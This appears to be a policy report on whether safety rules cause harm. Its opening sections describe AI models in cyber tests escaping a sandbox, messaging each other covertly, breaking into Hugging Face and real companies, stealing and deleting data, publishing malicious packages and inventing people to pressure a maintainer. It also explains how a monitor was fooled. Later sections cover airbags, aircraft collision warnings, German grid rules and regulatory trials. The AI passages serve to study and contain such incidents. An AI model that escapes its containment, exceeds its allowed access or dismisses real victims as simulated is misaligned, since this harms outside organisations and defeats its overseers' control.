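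In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the sandbox had no direct internet access but was connected to an internal service that supplied software packages. The models, chiefly one that OpenAI never meant to release, found flaws in that service and used it to reach the internet and leave messages for one another.

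While looking for answers to the test, the models then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers, obtained a limited amount of private data and copied some private test material into a public dataset. They also took full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI's customer data was unaffected.

One OpenAI team had already seen the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who responded to a July outage of the package service did not know how significant these findings were. Staff rebuilt the service and the tests resumed. The models also kept working on tasks that looked hopeless. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the models discussed in their messages.

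OpenAI already had software that checks a model's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not use it on this test. The current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI now requires this monitoring whenever it tests a similarly capable model with tools, and is isolating its sandboxes more thoroughly. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

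### Four incidents at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases, and *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* added a fourth in September. Anthropic ran all four tests in environments built by an outside partner, Irregular. Each model had to retrieve hidden data from a fictional target and was told that it had no internet access. But a misconfiguration had left the connection open, so the models could reach the internet without breaking out of the test environment.

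| Model | What it did | Harm | Response to signs that the target was real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Unauthorised access | Anthropic has not yet studied this case in depth |
| Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one | Took user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real and carried on |
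| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package | 15 real systems ran it, and the model entered a security company's database | Kept concluding that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's application | Unauthorised access | Eventually stopped |

In July, Anthropic said the cases were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which had been misinformed about the internet. It revised that view in September, after researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 test with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the model interpreted evidence in ways that let it continue and was reckless about harm.

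The attacks were also hard to find. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs, six of which had reached real victims. A random check of 1,000 runs would have had about a 96% chance of missing all six. Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of runs after they finished, and the two victims it managed to contact in July had not noticed the intrusions.

Anthropic paused its cyber tests and changed how it runs them. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also lists practices for outside organisations that test unreleased models with reduced safeguards. These organisations should check the sandbox before each test, confirm that the task has a solution, and monitor the model live so that they can stop it if it strays. They should also tell the model not to use the internet, rather than that there is no internet. If someone has left a connection open, the instruction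 still applies, but a model that was told there is no internet has a reason to think that real systems are simulated.

### The British institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government research body that tests advanced models. In late July, it ran one cyber challenge 122 times across seven models. In ten runs, a model acted against real people or organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Nine of the ten involved Mythos 5, one of the two models the US government had forced offline in June. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

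This failure came from assuming that a model would stay within its task, not from a fault in the sandbox. AISI had deliberately opened the internet connection so that the models could download tools, and it had switched off the developers' cyber filters. It had not told the models to leave outsiders alone, because earlier models had not seemed to need that instruction. AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic on 28 July, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. They found no resulting real-world harm, but in several cases only a vigilant person had prevented it.

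AISI published its findings on the model's behaviour in October, in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. The accompanying technical study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. AISI (2026) concluded that a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

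AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. It resumed most testing around 1 October, after restricting internet access, adding live monitoring and changing how it designs tests (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

### Did any rule require these tests?

No law specified any of these tests, or required the testers to switch off filters or leave a connection open. The attribution grade for the OpenAI test is *voluntary*, at least for the unreleased model that did most of the damage. OpenAI chose to run the test to learn what its models could do and which safeguards they needed.

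The AISI test was also voluntary, even though a government body ran it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI cannot legally compel companies to share their models and relies on their goodwill.

Anthropic's tests are harder to grade. Under company policy, it regularly runs them before releasing a model. But since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers to evaluate the most capable general-purpose models on the European market, including by attacking them to find weaknesses. The tests of models that Anthropic later released may have helped it comply, which would make them *compliance design* at most. The test of the internal research model was *voluntary*.

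The incidents are therefore evidence that testing can cause harm, but not that a testing mandate has done so. But mandates are moving closer to this kind of test. California requires large AI developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so a company's promise to test can become a legal duty. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, companies should give some outside evaluators the version of a released model with the fewest safeguards. If a law required this but had no rules on containment, companies would have a legal duty to create part of the hazard.

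### Keeping the tests and containing them

Abandoning the tests would probably be worse. Developers use the results to decide how strong a model's filters should be, and Anthropic found that Fable 5's filters would have blocked its three main incidents. Without tests, a company could release an equally capable model with weaker filters to millions of people. The incidents also exposed behaviour that Anthropic's pre-release checks had missed. In a later simulation of a task with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

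Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the tests had been offline as intended. But OpenAI's sandbox was supposed to be sealed, and its models still got out. So a safe test also needs a monitor that can stop the model, and the monitor should not rely only on the model's account of what it is doing. One of Anthropic's newer monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because it accepted the model's reasoning that the targets were simulated.

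Testers can also replace the live internet with a simulated one, which protects outsiders but makes the test less realistic. A model may behave differently if it suspects it is in a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning includes the claim that nothing is real.

Checking that a task can be solved is an easier precaution. Impossible or apparently impossible tasks were a factor at all three organisations. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the model to treat going beyond the task as the only way to succeed. But the hardest tests, which measure the limits of a model's ability, may have no known solution, so a model needs a safe way to give up on them. OpenAI is rewarding its models in training for stopping or asking for clarification when a task looks broken.

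### Does every medical device patch need approval?

Approval rules can cause harm by delaying repairs. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must clear a typical moderate-risk device, such as an infusion pump, before the maker can sell it. The maker must apply again for any later change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The FDA aims to decide within 90 days, excluding time waiting for the company's answers. If every security patch had to go through this process, patients could be exposed to a security flaw for 100 days even if the patch took only ten days to write.

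The FDA has said for years that it usually does not need to review a change made solely to strengthen security, though many people believe every patch needs fresh approval. The maker must still test and document the patch. If the same update also changes how a pump calculates doses, the maker may have to apply to the FDA, so it should release an urgent security fix separately from new features. When a company delays a routine patch because it has misread the rule, the rule did not require the delay.

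Some patches do need approval, and a case from 2017 suggests why. That August, the FDA approved a security update for about 465,000 Abbott pacemakers. There were no reports of hackers harming patients through the flaws it fixed. Based on earlier updates, Abbott estimated that 0.003% of devices would stop working completely and 0.023% would lose their settings. At those rates, updating every device would have disabled about 14 pacemakers and erased the settings of about 107. The FDA advised patients and doctors to discuss the update at the next regular visit, rather than telling every patient to get it immediately.

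Late patches cause harm too. In May 2017 the WannaCry attack disrupted about a third of the National Health Service trusts in England, which run hospitals and other services. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw two months earlier, but many machines had not received it. Approval rules did not cause most of that delay, since the trusts could have updated ordinary office computers themselves.

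### Approving changes in advance

A regulator can avoid some delays by approving a plan for future changes along with the original device. American law has allowed this since December 2022, under the name *predetermined change control plan*. The FDA's guidance for devices that use AI expects a plan to have three parts:

- a description of the changes the maker intends to make;
- the method for developing, testing and releasing them, including the results a change must achieve;
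- an assessment of the benefits and risks.

Suppose a company sells software that looks for tumours in chest scans and plans to retrain it on images from new scanners. Its plan might require each new version to find at least 95% of the tumours in a fixed set of test scans. If a version meets that requirement and the plan's other conditions, the company can release it without another application.

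These plans work best for changes that a company can foresee, so they exclude many emergency repairs. They can also create a common-cause failure. If the test scans include too few patients with a particular condition, every update could pass the same flawed test, and no regulator would review the individual versions.

### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The same problem arises under the EU's AI Act. Makers of high-risk AI systems must show that their systems meet the Act's requirements before selling them, and must repeat this *conformity assessment* after a *substantial modification*. A change is substantial if the original assessment did not foresee it and it either affects the system's compliance with the requirements or changes the purpose it was assessed for. For systems that keep learning after sale, changes that the maker planned and documented at the start do not count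 as substantial, much as under the American plans.

A small security patch that does not change the system's output will probably not count as a "substantial modification" under the EU AI Act. Retraining is less clear. Suppose a company finds that its recruitment software unfairly rejects older applicants and retrains it. Retraining should bring the software closer to what the Act requires, but because it affects compliance, a cautious lawyer might say the company needs a new assessment. The European Commission must write guidelines on substantial modification, and it could use them to clarify whether a change that only improves compliance counts.

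Even when a new assessment is required, makers of most stand-alone high-risk systems can do it themselves without a long wait for a regulator, although some biometric systems need an outside body. Two other rules in the Act may discourage repairs more. An organisation that substantially modifies a system it bought takes on the maker's legal duties, so an employer might hesitate to make its own fixes to the recruitment software. And most high-risk systems already in use when the duties begin are exempt until someone significantly changes their design, so a company could put off a safer redesign to keep the exemption.

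### Repairing first and reviewing afterwards

Regulators can speed up urgent repairs without giving up review. FDA guidance from 2016 encourages makers to act quickly on flaws that pose an unacceptable risk. The maker should tell customers within 30 days of learning about the flaw, suggest ways to reduce the risk in the meantime, and distribute a tested fix within 60 days. The FDA does not intend to enforce one of its usual reporting requirements if the flaw has caused no known death or serious injury and the maker shares information through an industry security group. Under the AI Act's emergency route, national authorities can allow a high-risk system into use for a limited period before its assessment is complete, for example to protect life or health.

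An emergency-change procedure for AI systems could combine these ideas:

1. The company limits the change to the flaw and adds no new features.
2. It tests the change on an isolated copy and keeps the previous version ready.
3. Someone who did not write the change approves it.
4. The company notifies the regulator and releases the change to a small share of users.
5. It extends the release if the results are good, and completes a full review by a fixed deadline.

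Without the deadline, a company could use the emergency route for ordinary updates. If the review finds a problem, the company should not automatically restore the old version, since that would bring back the original flaw. Switching off the affected function, as Medtronic did with its internet updates, may be safer.

Releasing a change in stages catches common faults much better than rare ones. If Abbott's update had gone first to 1% of the pacemakers, or 4,650 devices, there would have been about a 13% chance of seeing at least one complete failure. A small first release is therefore a poor substitute for laboratory testing and review when a rare fault could kill someone, though it may be enough for a change that users can easily reverse, such as a new filter on a chatbot.

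## Do these rules still prevent more harm than they cause?

A collection of accidents can show how safety rules go wrong but not how often, because it leaves out the times the rules worked. Investigators wrote long official reports on the Heathrow fire and the 737 MAX crashes, but when a pilot feels the controls grow heavy and backs away from a stall, usually nobody records it.

Suppose two safeguards have each killed 20 people, but one has saved 2,000 lives and the other has saved five. Their accident files could look identical, since each contains 20 deaths. To tell the safeguards apart, someone has to estimate how many people would have died without each one.

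The share of accidents that a safeguard causes can also be misleading. Suppose there would be 100 collisions without a warning system. The system prevents 97 of them, misses three and causes two new ones. It therefore causes 40% of the five collisions that still happen, even though there are 95 fewer than there would be without it.

Some of the harm that rules cause is just as hard to see. If a patient dies while a better device waits for approval, no accident report will mention the approval rule. Counting accidents can therefore make rules look either better or worse than they are.

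### Airbags

American airbags are probably the best-measured case, because the regulator counted the people they killed and estimated how many they saved. In 1984 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered carmakers to phase in protection that required no action from the driver, either airbags or automatic seat belts. A 1991 law then required airbags for both front seats in all cars built after 1 September 1997, and in light trucks a year later.

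Cars also had to pass two crash tests into a rigid barrier at 30 mph (48 km/h), one with belted dummies and one with unbelted. Only 14% of drivers wore belts in 1983, so the unbelted test made sense. But an unbelted adult keeps moving at nearly 30 mph while the car stops, and the bag has to fill before that person leaves the seat. Kahane (2006) explains in *An Evaluation of the 1998-1999 Redesign of Frontal Air Bags* that some bags therefore inflated with enough force to kill anyone within the first two or three inches of their path.

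Airbags endangered people who sat close to them, often children. A rear-facing infant seat held the baby's head near the bag, and unbelted children slid forward when the driver braked. Short drivers who sat close to the wheel were also at risk. According to NHTSA's *Special Crash Investigations*, airbags killed more than 290 people from 1990 to 2008 who should have survived their minor or moderate crashes. About 68% were passengers, and more than 90% of those passengers were infants or children.

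Regulators required the unbelted test but did not specify how hard an airbag should inflate. Carmakers chose forceful bags to comply, though their choice was limited because they doubted that weaker bags would readily pass.

Over roughly the same period, NHTSA estimated, airbags saved 27,022 people. The estimates for each seat give a less comfortable picture than the total.

| Group | Saved | Killed by the airbag | Saved for each person killed |
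| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drivers and front passengers, to 2008 | 27,022 | About 290 | 93 |
| Drivers, to 2008 | 22,126 | About 93 | 238 |
| Front passengers, to 2008 | 4,896 | About 197 | 25 |
| Front passengers, to November 1996 | 164 | At least 31 | 5 |

The last row comes from a count that NHTSA made while it was deciding what to do, and all 31 deaths in it were of children. Kahane reports that early airbags raised the overall risk of death for children up to about age ten. Investigators blamed the airbag for 146 deaths of children in seats with the early design, equivalent to about 42% of all child deaths in those seats in frontal crashes. For drivers, the figure was under 0.3%. In 1980, NHTSA had predicted that airbags would, on balance, protect small children.

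Airbags have still prevented far more deaths than they have caused. The total number of lives saved rests on an estimate that airbags cut deaths by 11%, which implies that about 219,000 people died despite having one. Preventing only about 0.13% of deaths would have been enough to offset the 290 that airbags caused, so the 11% estimate could be far too high without changing the conclusion. Some carmakers would have fitted airbags without a mandate, as Mercedes-Benz did, so the mandate deserves less of both the credit and the blame.

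In March 1997 NHTSA let carmakers replace the unbelted barrier test with one that slowed the dummy more gradually. By the start of the 1999 model year almost every model used the new test, and most had weaker air bags. Kahane compared old and new designs on the road between 1998 and 2003. The new bags killed 83% fewer children per registered vehicle-year. NHTSA had feared that deaths among unbelted adults might rise by up to 16%, but Kahane found no significant change in deaths among adults, belted or not.

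NHTSA also allowed off switches and joined a campaign to put children in the back seat. Later airbags could stay off or inflate more gently if a child was in the seat. The agency kept the mandate and removed nearly all of the harm, confirming a single airbag death in 2008.

### Do drivers give the benefit back?

The 27,022 figure leaves out some deaths, but its larger weakness is that it measures only how well an airbag protects people once a crash has happened. It would miss any extra crashes by drivers who felt safer. If drivers with airbags had about 12% more serious crashes, that would cancel the entire 11% saving.

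The economist Sam Peltzman made this argument about earlier car safety rules. His 1975 paper, *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, reported signs that drivers had taken more risks since regulation began. According to Peltzman and Strong's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, his research assistant estimated what the death rate would have been without seat belts and found no benefit from the rules. Peltzman concluded that people in cars had become safer but more people outside them were dying.

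An example with invented numbers shows how much more often drivers would have to crash to cancel the benefit of a safety device. Suppose crashes kill 800 car occupants and 200 pedestrians a year, and the device cuts an occupant's chance of dying in a crash by 40%. If nobody drives differently, it saves 320 lives. If drivers crash 10% more often, it saves 272 occupants but 20 more pedestrians die, for a net saving of 252 lives. Crashes would have to rise by about 47% to cancel the whole saving.

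Most later researchers found a smaller response than Peltzman had:

- Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, pointed to other studies in which belts and safer car designs had substantially reduced deaths among occupants.
- Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some extra risk-taking, but the protection from the equipment appeared to "swamp" it.
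- Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no offset.
- Chirinko and Harper (1992), in *Buckle-Up or Slow-Down?*, disagreed. They estimated a sizeable offset, though imprecisely, and expected new restraint rules to have only a modest net effect.
- Alma Cohen and Liran Einav used data on how many people in each state actually wore belts. According to the abstract quoted by Schneier, in *Seat Belt Usage and Compensating Behavior*, belts reduced total deaths by much less than NHTSA assumed, but the data gave no significant support to the idea that belted drivers take more risks.

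In the interview with Peltzman and Strong, Peltzman now calls his seat-belt research "a primitive piece of work" and says he never advised anyone against wearing a belt. He still expects some offset from any regulation, and says his critics dispute only its size. Judging by the evidence since 1975, the offset is usually too small to cancel the benefit of a car safety rule.

### Collision and terrain warnings

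Airliners are a second case with usable figures. After mid-air collisions over two California cities, San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos in 1986, the United States required large aircraft to carry a Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). It tracks nearby aircraft by radio and tells pilots to climb or descend if a collision looks likely. When both aircraft have it, the two systems give opposite instructions.

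Jet airliners now collide in mid-air about once in every 650 million flight hours. That rate is almost a hundred times lower than in 1970, according to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025). Better radar and air traffic control explain part of the fall, so researchers estimate the effect of TCAS by simulating encounters with and without it. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025) explains that a fair comparison has to include both the collisions the system fails to prevent and any it causes.

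| Assumption | Estimated cut in risk | Collisions left out of every 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One aircraft adds TCAS, whatever others carry (EUROCONTROL) | More than 3-fold | Fewer than 33 |
| One of the two aircraft has TCAS (Katz and colleagues) | About 8-fold | About 12 |
| The system's decision rules, tested in a model (EUROCONTROL) | About 20-fold | About 5 |
| Both aircraft have TCAS and both crews respond (Katz and colleagues) | About 62-fold | About 2 |

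The bottom row is probably too hopeful, because crews often respond badly. In European radar data, pilots were correctly following only 55% of first instructions eight seconds after receiving them. Over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, one crew followed TCAS while the other obeyed a controller's instruction to do the opposite of what TCAS advised, and 71 people died. Safeguards can also interfere with each other. A false terrain warning, which satellite spoofing can cause, blocks TCAS instructions until ten seconds after the warning ends. The 20-fold estimate leaves out such problems because it covers only the decision rules. Still, by the most cautious estimate, TCAS removes about two-thirds of the risk.

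The evidence for terrain warnings is weaker. In the early 2000s Don Bateman, chief engineer at Honeywell, which makes the equipment, compared the risk of flying into terrain for large jets from different regions. In North America and western Europe, where the equipment was compulsory, the risk had fallen a hundredfold since 1975, to one in 93 million flights. Elsewhere it was one in 16 million (Learmount, *North America and western Europe's accidents fall*). Bateman credited the mandate with only part of the improvement, and regions also differ in airports, radar and training.

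Bateman also kept a database of warnings. FlightGlobal reported that it held more than 30 cases in which a timely warning might have prevented a crash. A log of near misses is one of the few ways to find evidence of avoided accidents, although a manufacturer has a reason to overcount them.

### When "it will backfire" is a sound argument

In a 1991 book, the economist Albert Hirschman traced a standard argument against reform through two centuries of debate about the French Revolution, the right to vote and the welfare state. Opponents said each reform would produce the opposite of what its supporters wanted, an argument Hirschman called the *perversity thesis*. He accepted that some reforms backfire, but he thought people made the claim far more often than the facts justified. The argument is convenient because it lets people oppose a reform without opposing its aim.

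Four years later John Graham, who had co-written the 1984 study of Peltzman's claim, and Jonathan Wiener argued that governments should check every rule for side effects, comparing the risk it reduces with the risks it creates and asking who bears each one. Early airbags, for example, protected adults but endangered some children. Graham and Wiener also urged governments to look for options that reduce several risks together. The weaker airbags came close to this, since they saved children with no measurable harm to adults. In 2002 the lawyers Samuel Rascoff and Richard Revesz objected that such analysis tends to be lopsided, because people search harder for a rule's hidden harms than for its hidden benefits.

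A critic's warning about a rule deserves weight if the critic explains who will get hurt and how, in enough detail for someone to check. The critic should also compare the harm with the benefit and say what change to the rule would answer the objection. Someone who opposes every possible version of a rule probably has a reason other than the harm they cite.

Testing can reveal the harm a safety measure might cause before anyone dies. Laboratory simulations in the 1970s suggested that an inflating airbag could injure a child close to it, about 20 years before crash data confirmed the danger. That warning was specific enough for engineers to act on, unlike a general prediction that airbags would make driving more dangerous.

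### What anyone has measured about AI rules

Researchers have measured the effects of a few individual safeguards well, such as the drug-order block in Philadelphia, because they could compare people who had the safeguard with people who did not. They have very little to compare for rules and official orders aimed at advanced AI.

| Rule or practice | Harm caused | Harm prevented |
| --- | --- | --- |
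| US order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline | Lost access for up to 19 days, with no count of the consequences | Unknown |
| Hacking tests on AI models, mostly voluntary | Several break-ins at real organisations | Not measured |
| EU duties on logging and human oversight | None yet, because most start in December 2027 | None yet |
| California's SB 1047 | None, because it never became law | None |

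The prediction that a weak safety minimum can backfire also comes from a model, not from data on real companies.

People often turn to history to fill this gap. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have covered AI models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10²⁶ calculations. It would have required their developers to assess the risks and be able to shut the models down completely.

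Critics who think the bill was too vague can cite an 1838 American steamboat law, which told inspectors to check that boilers were safe but did not define "safe". Boilers kept exploding. Congress wrote detailed standards in 1852 and created a national inspection service in 1871. Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 is a precedent for the complaint that the bill was too strict. It required someone to walk ahead of every self-propelled road vehicle with a red flag and set a speed limit of 4 mph, or 2 mph in towns. Parliament was thinking of steam engines of up to 14 tons, but the law also held back much lighter cars until 1896, and many writers blame it for Britain's late start in carmaking.

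Both stories are plausible, so the answer largely depends on which one you choose. To test them, a historian would need steamboat deaths per passenger before and after each law, or the number of injuries that the red flag prevented. A late start in carmaking is also a different kind of harm from an injury, so weighing them against each other requires deciding how much each matters.

Critics of SB 1047 predicted that training would become cheaper and that powerful models would fall below the bill's $100 million threshold. By early 2025 Anthropic had trained Claude 3.7 for a few tens of millions of dollars, with slightly fewer than 10²⁶ calculations, so the bill would not have covered it. This is good evidence that the bill would have missed some capable models, but not that it would have caused harm. Critics also predicted that it would slow development and discourage companies from releasing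 open models, but nobody can test those predictions because the bill was vetoed.

Legislators could make the next rule easier to judge by phasing it in. Carmakers had to fit automatic protection to 10% of their 1987 cars, then to 25%, 40% and finally 100% in later years, so similar cars with and without it were on the road at the same time. An AI rule could start with some companies or some uses, while everyone reported accidents, near misses and false activations in the same way.

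That would work for common problems, but not for the catastrophes that SB 1047 was meant to prevent. Suppose the chance of one is 1% a year and a rule cuts it in half. Over 20 years, the chance of seeing no catastrophe would be about 82% without the rule and 90% with it, so 20 years without one would be almost no evidence of whether the rule worked. The evidence would have to come from experiments and simulations, as it did for children and airbags in the 1970s.

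## How can a draft rule be tested before it is enacted?

German engineers found a dangerous flaw in a safety rule before it caused a blackout, but hundreds of thousands of solar installations had already followed the rule, and correcting them took years. Finding the flaw in the draft would have cost far less.

### The 50.2 hertz problem

The current in Europe's grid alternates at 50 hertz, or 50 cycles a second. The frequency rises when power plants supply more electricity than people use. Under requirements introduced in 2005 and 2006, generators on Germany's low-voltage network, including rooftop solar panels, had to switch off immediately if the frequency reached 50.2 hertz.

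The rule made sense while there were few panels. A high frequency means too much power, and switching off a generator reduces the excess. *The German 50.2 Hz problem*, by DNV, a company that tests and certifies energy equipment, calls the rule appropriate in itself.

But by mid-2012 Germany had about 31 gigawatts (GW) of solar capacity, about 70% of it on the low-voltage network. Michael Döring, of the consultancy Ecofys, wrote that up to 14 GW could switch off at once in the worst case. The European grid was built to cope with a sudden loss of 3 GW. On a sunny day, a brief surplus could have become a shortage more than four times what the grid was built to handle. The frequency in Germany had already reached 50.2 hertz twice, during the Italian blackout of 2003 and a European grid failure in 2006, but both events happened at night, when solar panels produce nothing.

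Reconnecting was also dangerous, because if all the panels came back at once, they could push the frequency over the limit and switch off again.

Under the new standard, an installation gradually reduces its output as the grid's frequency rises from 50.2 to 51.5 hertz. Some older inverters, the devices that convert a panel's current for the grid, could not do this, so engineers planned to give them different cut-off frequencies. If the cut-offs for 9 GW of capacity were spread evenly over that range, each rise of 0.1 hertz would remove about 0.7 GW, well within the reserve.

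VDE/FNN's *Nachrüstung von Solarstromanlagen zur Lösung der 50,2-Hz-Problematik geplant* (2011), a press release from a German standards body, summarises a study that recommended changing about 315,000 existing solar installations with a combined capacity of about 9 GW. The study estimated the cost at €65 million to €175 million, or roughly €200 to €550 per installation. Döring later put the number of installations at about 400,000. Most needed only new software or settings, but a technician usually had to visit. pv magazine's *Germany retrofits 200,000 PV installations to meet 50 Hz requirement* (2014) reports that Germany had changed about 200,000 by August 2014, four months before the deadline for all of them.

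The attribution grade is *required*, because the rule set the exact threshold and the installers had followed it. Researchers then found a similar problem at the other end of the frequency range. *Grid-related ancillary services*, from the German economics ministry (BMWi), reports that wind farms and other plants with a total capacity of 27 GW would switch off if the frequency fell to 49.5 hertz. This would worsen the power shortage that a low frequency indicates. About 21,000 more plants needed new settings.

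### How STPA works

*System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA) is a method that looks for control actions that become unsafe in some context, even when no part is broken. It grew out of the work of the engineer Nancy Leveson, whose ideas Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, applies to AI. Analysts could have used it on the German rule as follows:

1. They list the *losses* they want to prevent, such as people losing power.
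2. They identify the *hazards*, which are states of the whole system that lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. One is a frequency that grid operators can't bring back to normal.
3. They draw the *control structure*, which shows who or what controls each part and what information comes back. Standard-setters choose the threshold, manufacturers program it, and each inverter measures the frequency and acts alone. Grid operators manage the reserve but can't adjust most rooftop inverters from a distance.
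4. They look for *unsafe control actions* by asking when each command would create a hazard.
5. They write *causal scenarios* that explain how each unsafe action could come about.

The fourth step uses a standard set of questions. For the command to switch off, they produce these answers:

| How the command could be unsafe | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | Panels keep running while the frequency climbs |
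| Giving it creates a hazard | More panels switch off than the reserve can replace |
| It comes at the wrong time | Panels wait too long, then switch off when the surplus has passed |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | Panels all reconnect before the grid is stable |

The fifth step shows why the second row could happen with no broken equipment. Each inverter measures the frequency correctly and follows its settings, but has no information about how many others are about to switch off. Leveson argues that accidents often happen when a controller's model of a process does not match the process. Here, the standard was still based on the assumption that the grid had very little solar power. The analysts could turn this scenario into a requirement that the capacity switching off at any one frequency stay below the reserve.

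In an older method, failure modes and effects analysis, analysts work out how each component could break and trace the consequences. This would identify a faulty frequency sensor or a stuck switch, but it would probably miss the 50.2 hertz problem, because an inverter that switched off at that frequency was working properly. The method is still a good way to examine a part like Fermi 1's zirconium liners, which did harm by coming loose.

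STPA does not estimate how likely a scenario is, and it can miss a hazard if the analysts leave something important out of their diagram. Dobbe gives the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud, partly on the basis of a risk classification system. An analysis of the software alone would have left out what a false accusation does to a family. Dobbe argues that including this effect would have shown the need for safeguards such as a proper way to dispute the result.

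### Simulations and load tests

DNV says that connecting a real inverter to a simulated grid would have revealed the German problem in advance, whereas testing single inverters could not. But the engineers would also have had to simulate a grid with much more solar power, because the rule would have passed in a simulation of the grid as it was in 2005.

A simulation of a draft rule should therefore vary the number of machines that will follow it as well as the faults they might have. It can be simple at first. *Mitigation Measures for Photovoltaics Retrofit* (Maslo and Kasembe, 2018) studied the German problem with two models of the European grid, one of which treated the whole grid as a single point.

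A load test gives a real system more and more work until it slows down or fails. Before the San Francisco blackout, for example, Waymo could have sent its remote staff simulated requests from hundreds of cars at dark traffic lights. The test would have shown how many requests a minute the staff could answer before a queue formed.

### Exercises with the organisations involved

Simulations are less reliable when the outcome depends on what people decide to do. In a multi-party exercise, the organisations themselves say how they would act. The Bank of England (2024) ran one with around 50 banks, insurers, pension schemes and investment funds. It described an imaginary two-week shock to financial markets and asked each firm how it would respond. It then combined the answers, made the scenario worse to reflect them, and asked the firms to reconsider.

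Many funds expected to raise cash through *repo*, short-term borrowing secured on bonds. The banks' answers suggested that, of the participants relying on extra repo, over a third had at least one fund that every participating bank would refuse. A regulator who examined each firm's plan on its own might have judged it sound.

The exercise also revealed a side effect of an earlier safety measure. In 2022, funds that help British pension schemes manage interest-rate risk had been forced to sell government bonds as prices fell. Regulators responded by telling these funds to hold larger reserves. In the exercise, the reserves helped protect the government bond market, but the funds then rushed to refill them:

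1. The funds asked pension schemes for an estimated £16.5 billion.
2. The schemes raised much of it by selling other investments, including shares in corporate bond funds.
3. Those bond funds had to sell about £7 billion of assets to pay them.
4. Insurers and others were selling corporate bonds too, while banks would take on only about £4 billion of the main sterling ones.

About £3 billion of orders to sell corporate bonds had no buyer at first. The reserves had moved some of the pressure from one market to another. At least some funds were *required* to hold reserves, but the rush to refill them was closer to *compliance design*, because managers wanted a margin above the minimum and mostly followed pre-agreed lists of assets to sell. Regulators could reduce the pressure by giving funds longer to refill their reserves after a shock.

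A regulator could test a draft rule by running the same scenario twice, once under the existing rules and once under the draft. The regulator would learn more from the difference between the results than from either result alone.

### Trials with a comparison group

A trial shows what firms do when money is at stake, whereas firms in an exercise lose nothing if they predict their own behaviour wrongly.

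From 1938, American rules restricted *short selling*, in which an investor sells borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back more cheaply. The New York Stock Exchange's "uptick rule" generally stopped short sellers from selling while the price was falling. In May 2005 the SEC suspended the restriction for 1,000 stocks, every third one on a list ranked by trading volume, and kept it for the others. Early studies found only modest effects on trading costs and other measures of market quality. The SEC abolished the restriction for all stocks in July 2007.

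Boehmer, Jones and Zhang (2019), in *Potential pilot problems*, found that the comparison was flawed. During the trial, short selling became more aggressive in the exempt shares and less aggressive in the others, probably because traders had moved to the exempt shares. If a measure of aggressive selling starts at 100 in both groups, then rises to 110 in the exempt shares and falls to 95 in the others, a simple comparison gives an effect of 15, although the measure rose by only 10 in the exempt shares.

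When the SEC abolished the rule for all shares, short selling became more aggressive even in the shares that were already exempt, probably because traders could now sell long lists of shares together. A trial that exempted only some shares could not have shown this effect.

AI companies could run into the same difficulty. If a trial required stricter filters on half of all models, people looking for help with a cyberattack could switch to the other half. Misuse would fall in one group and rise in the other, and the filters would look more effective than they were.

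A trial also shows only what happens in the conditions in which it runs. *Unshackling Short Sellers* (Boehmer, Jones and Zhang, 2008) found no evidence that abolishing the rule contributed to the market volatility of July and August 2007. After the much larger financial crisis that followed, the SEC brought back a restriction in 2010, but only for shares that had fallen by at least 10% in a day. Regulators were under pressure to act, so their decision does not prove that the trial's result was wrong, but a trial in ordinary markets could provide little evidence about a crash.

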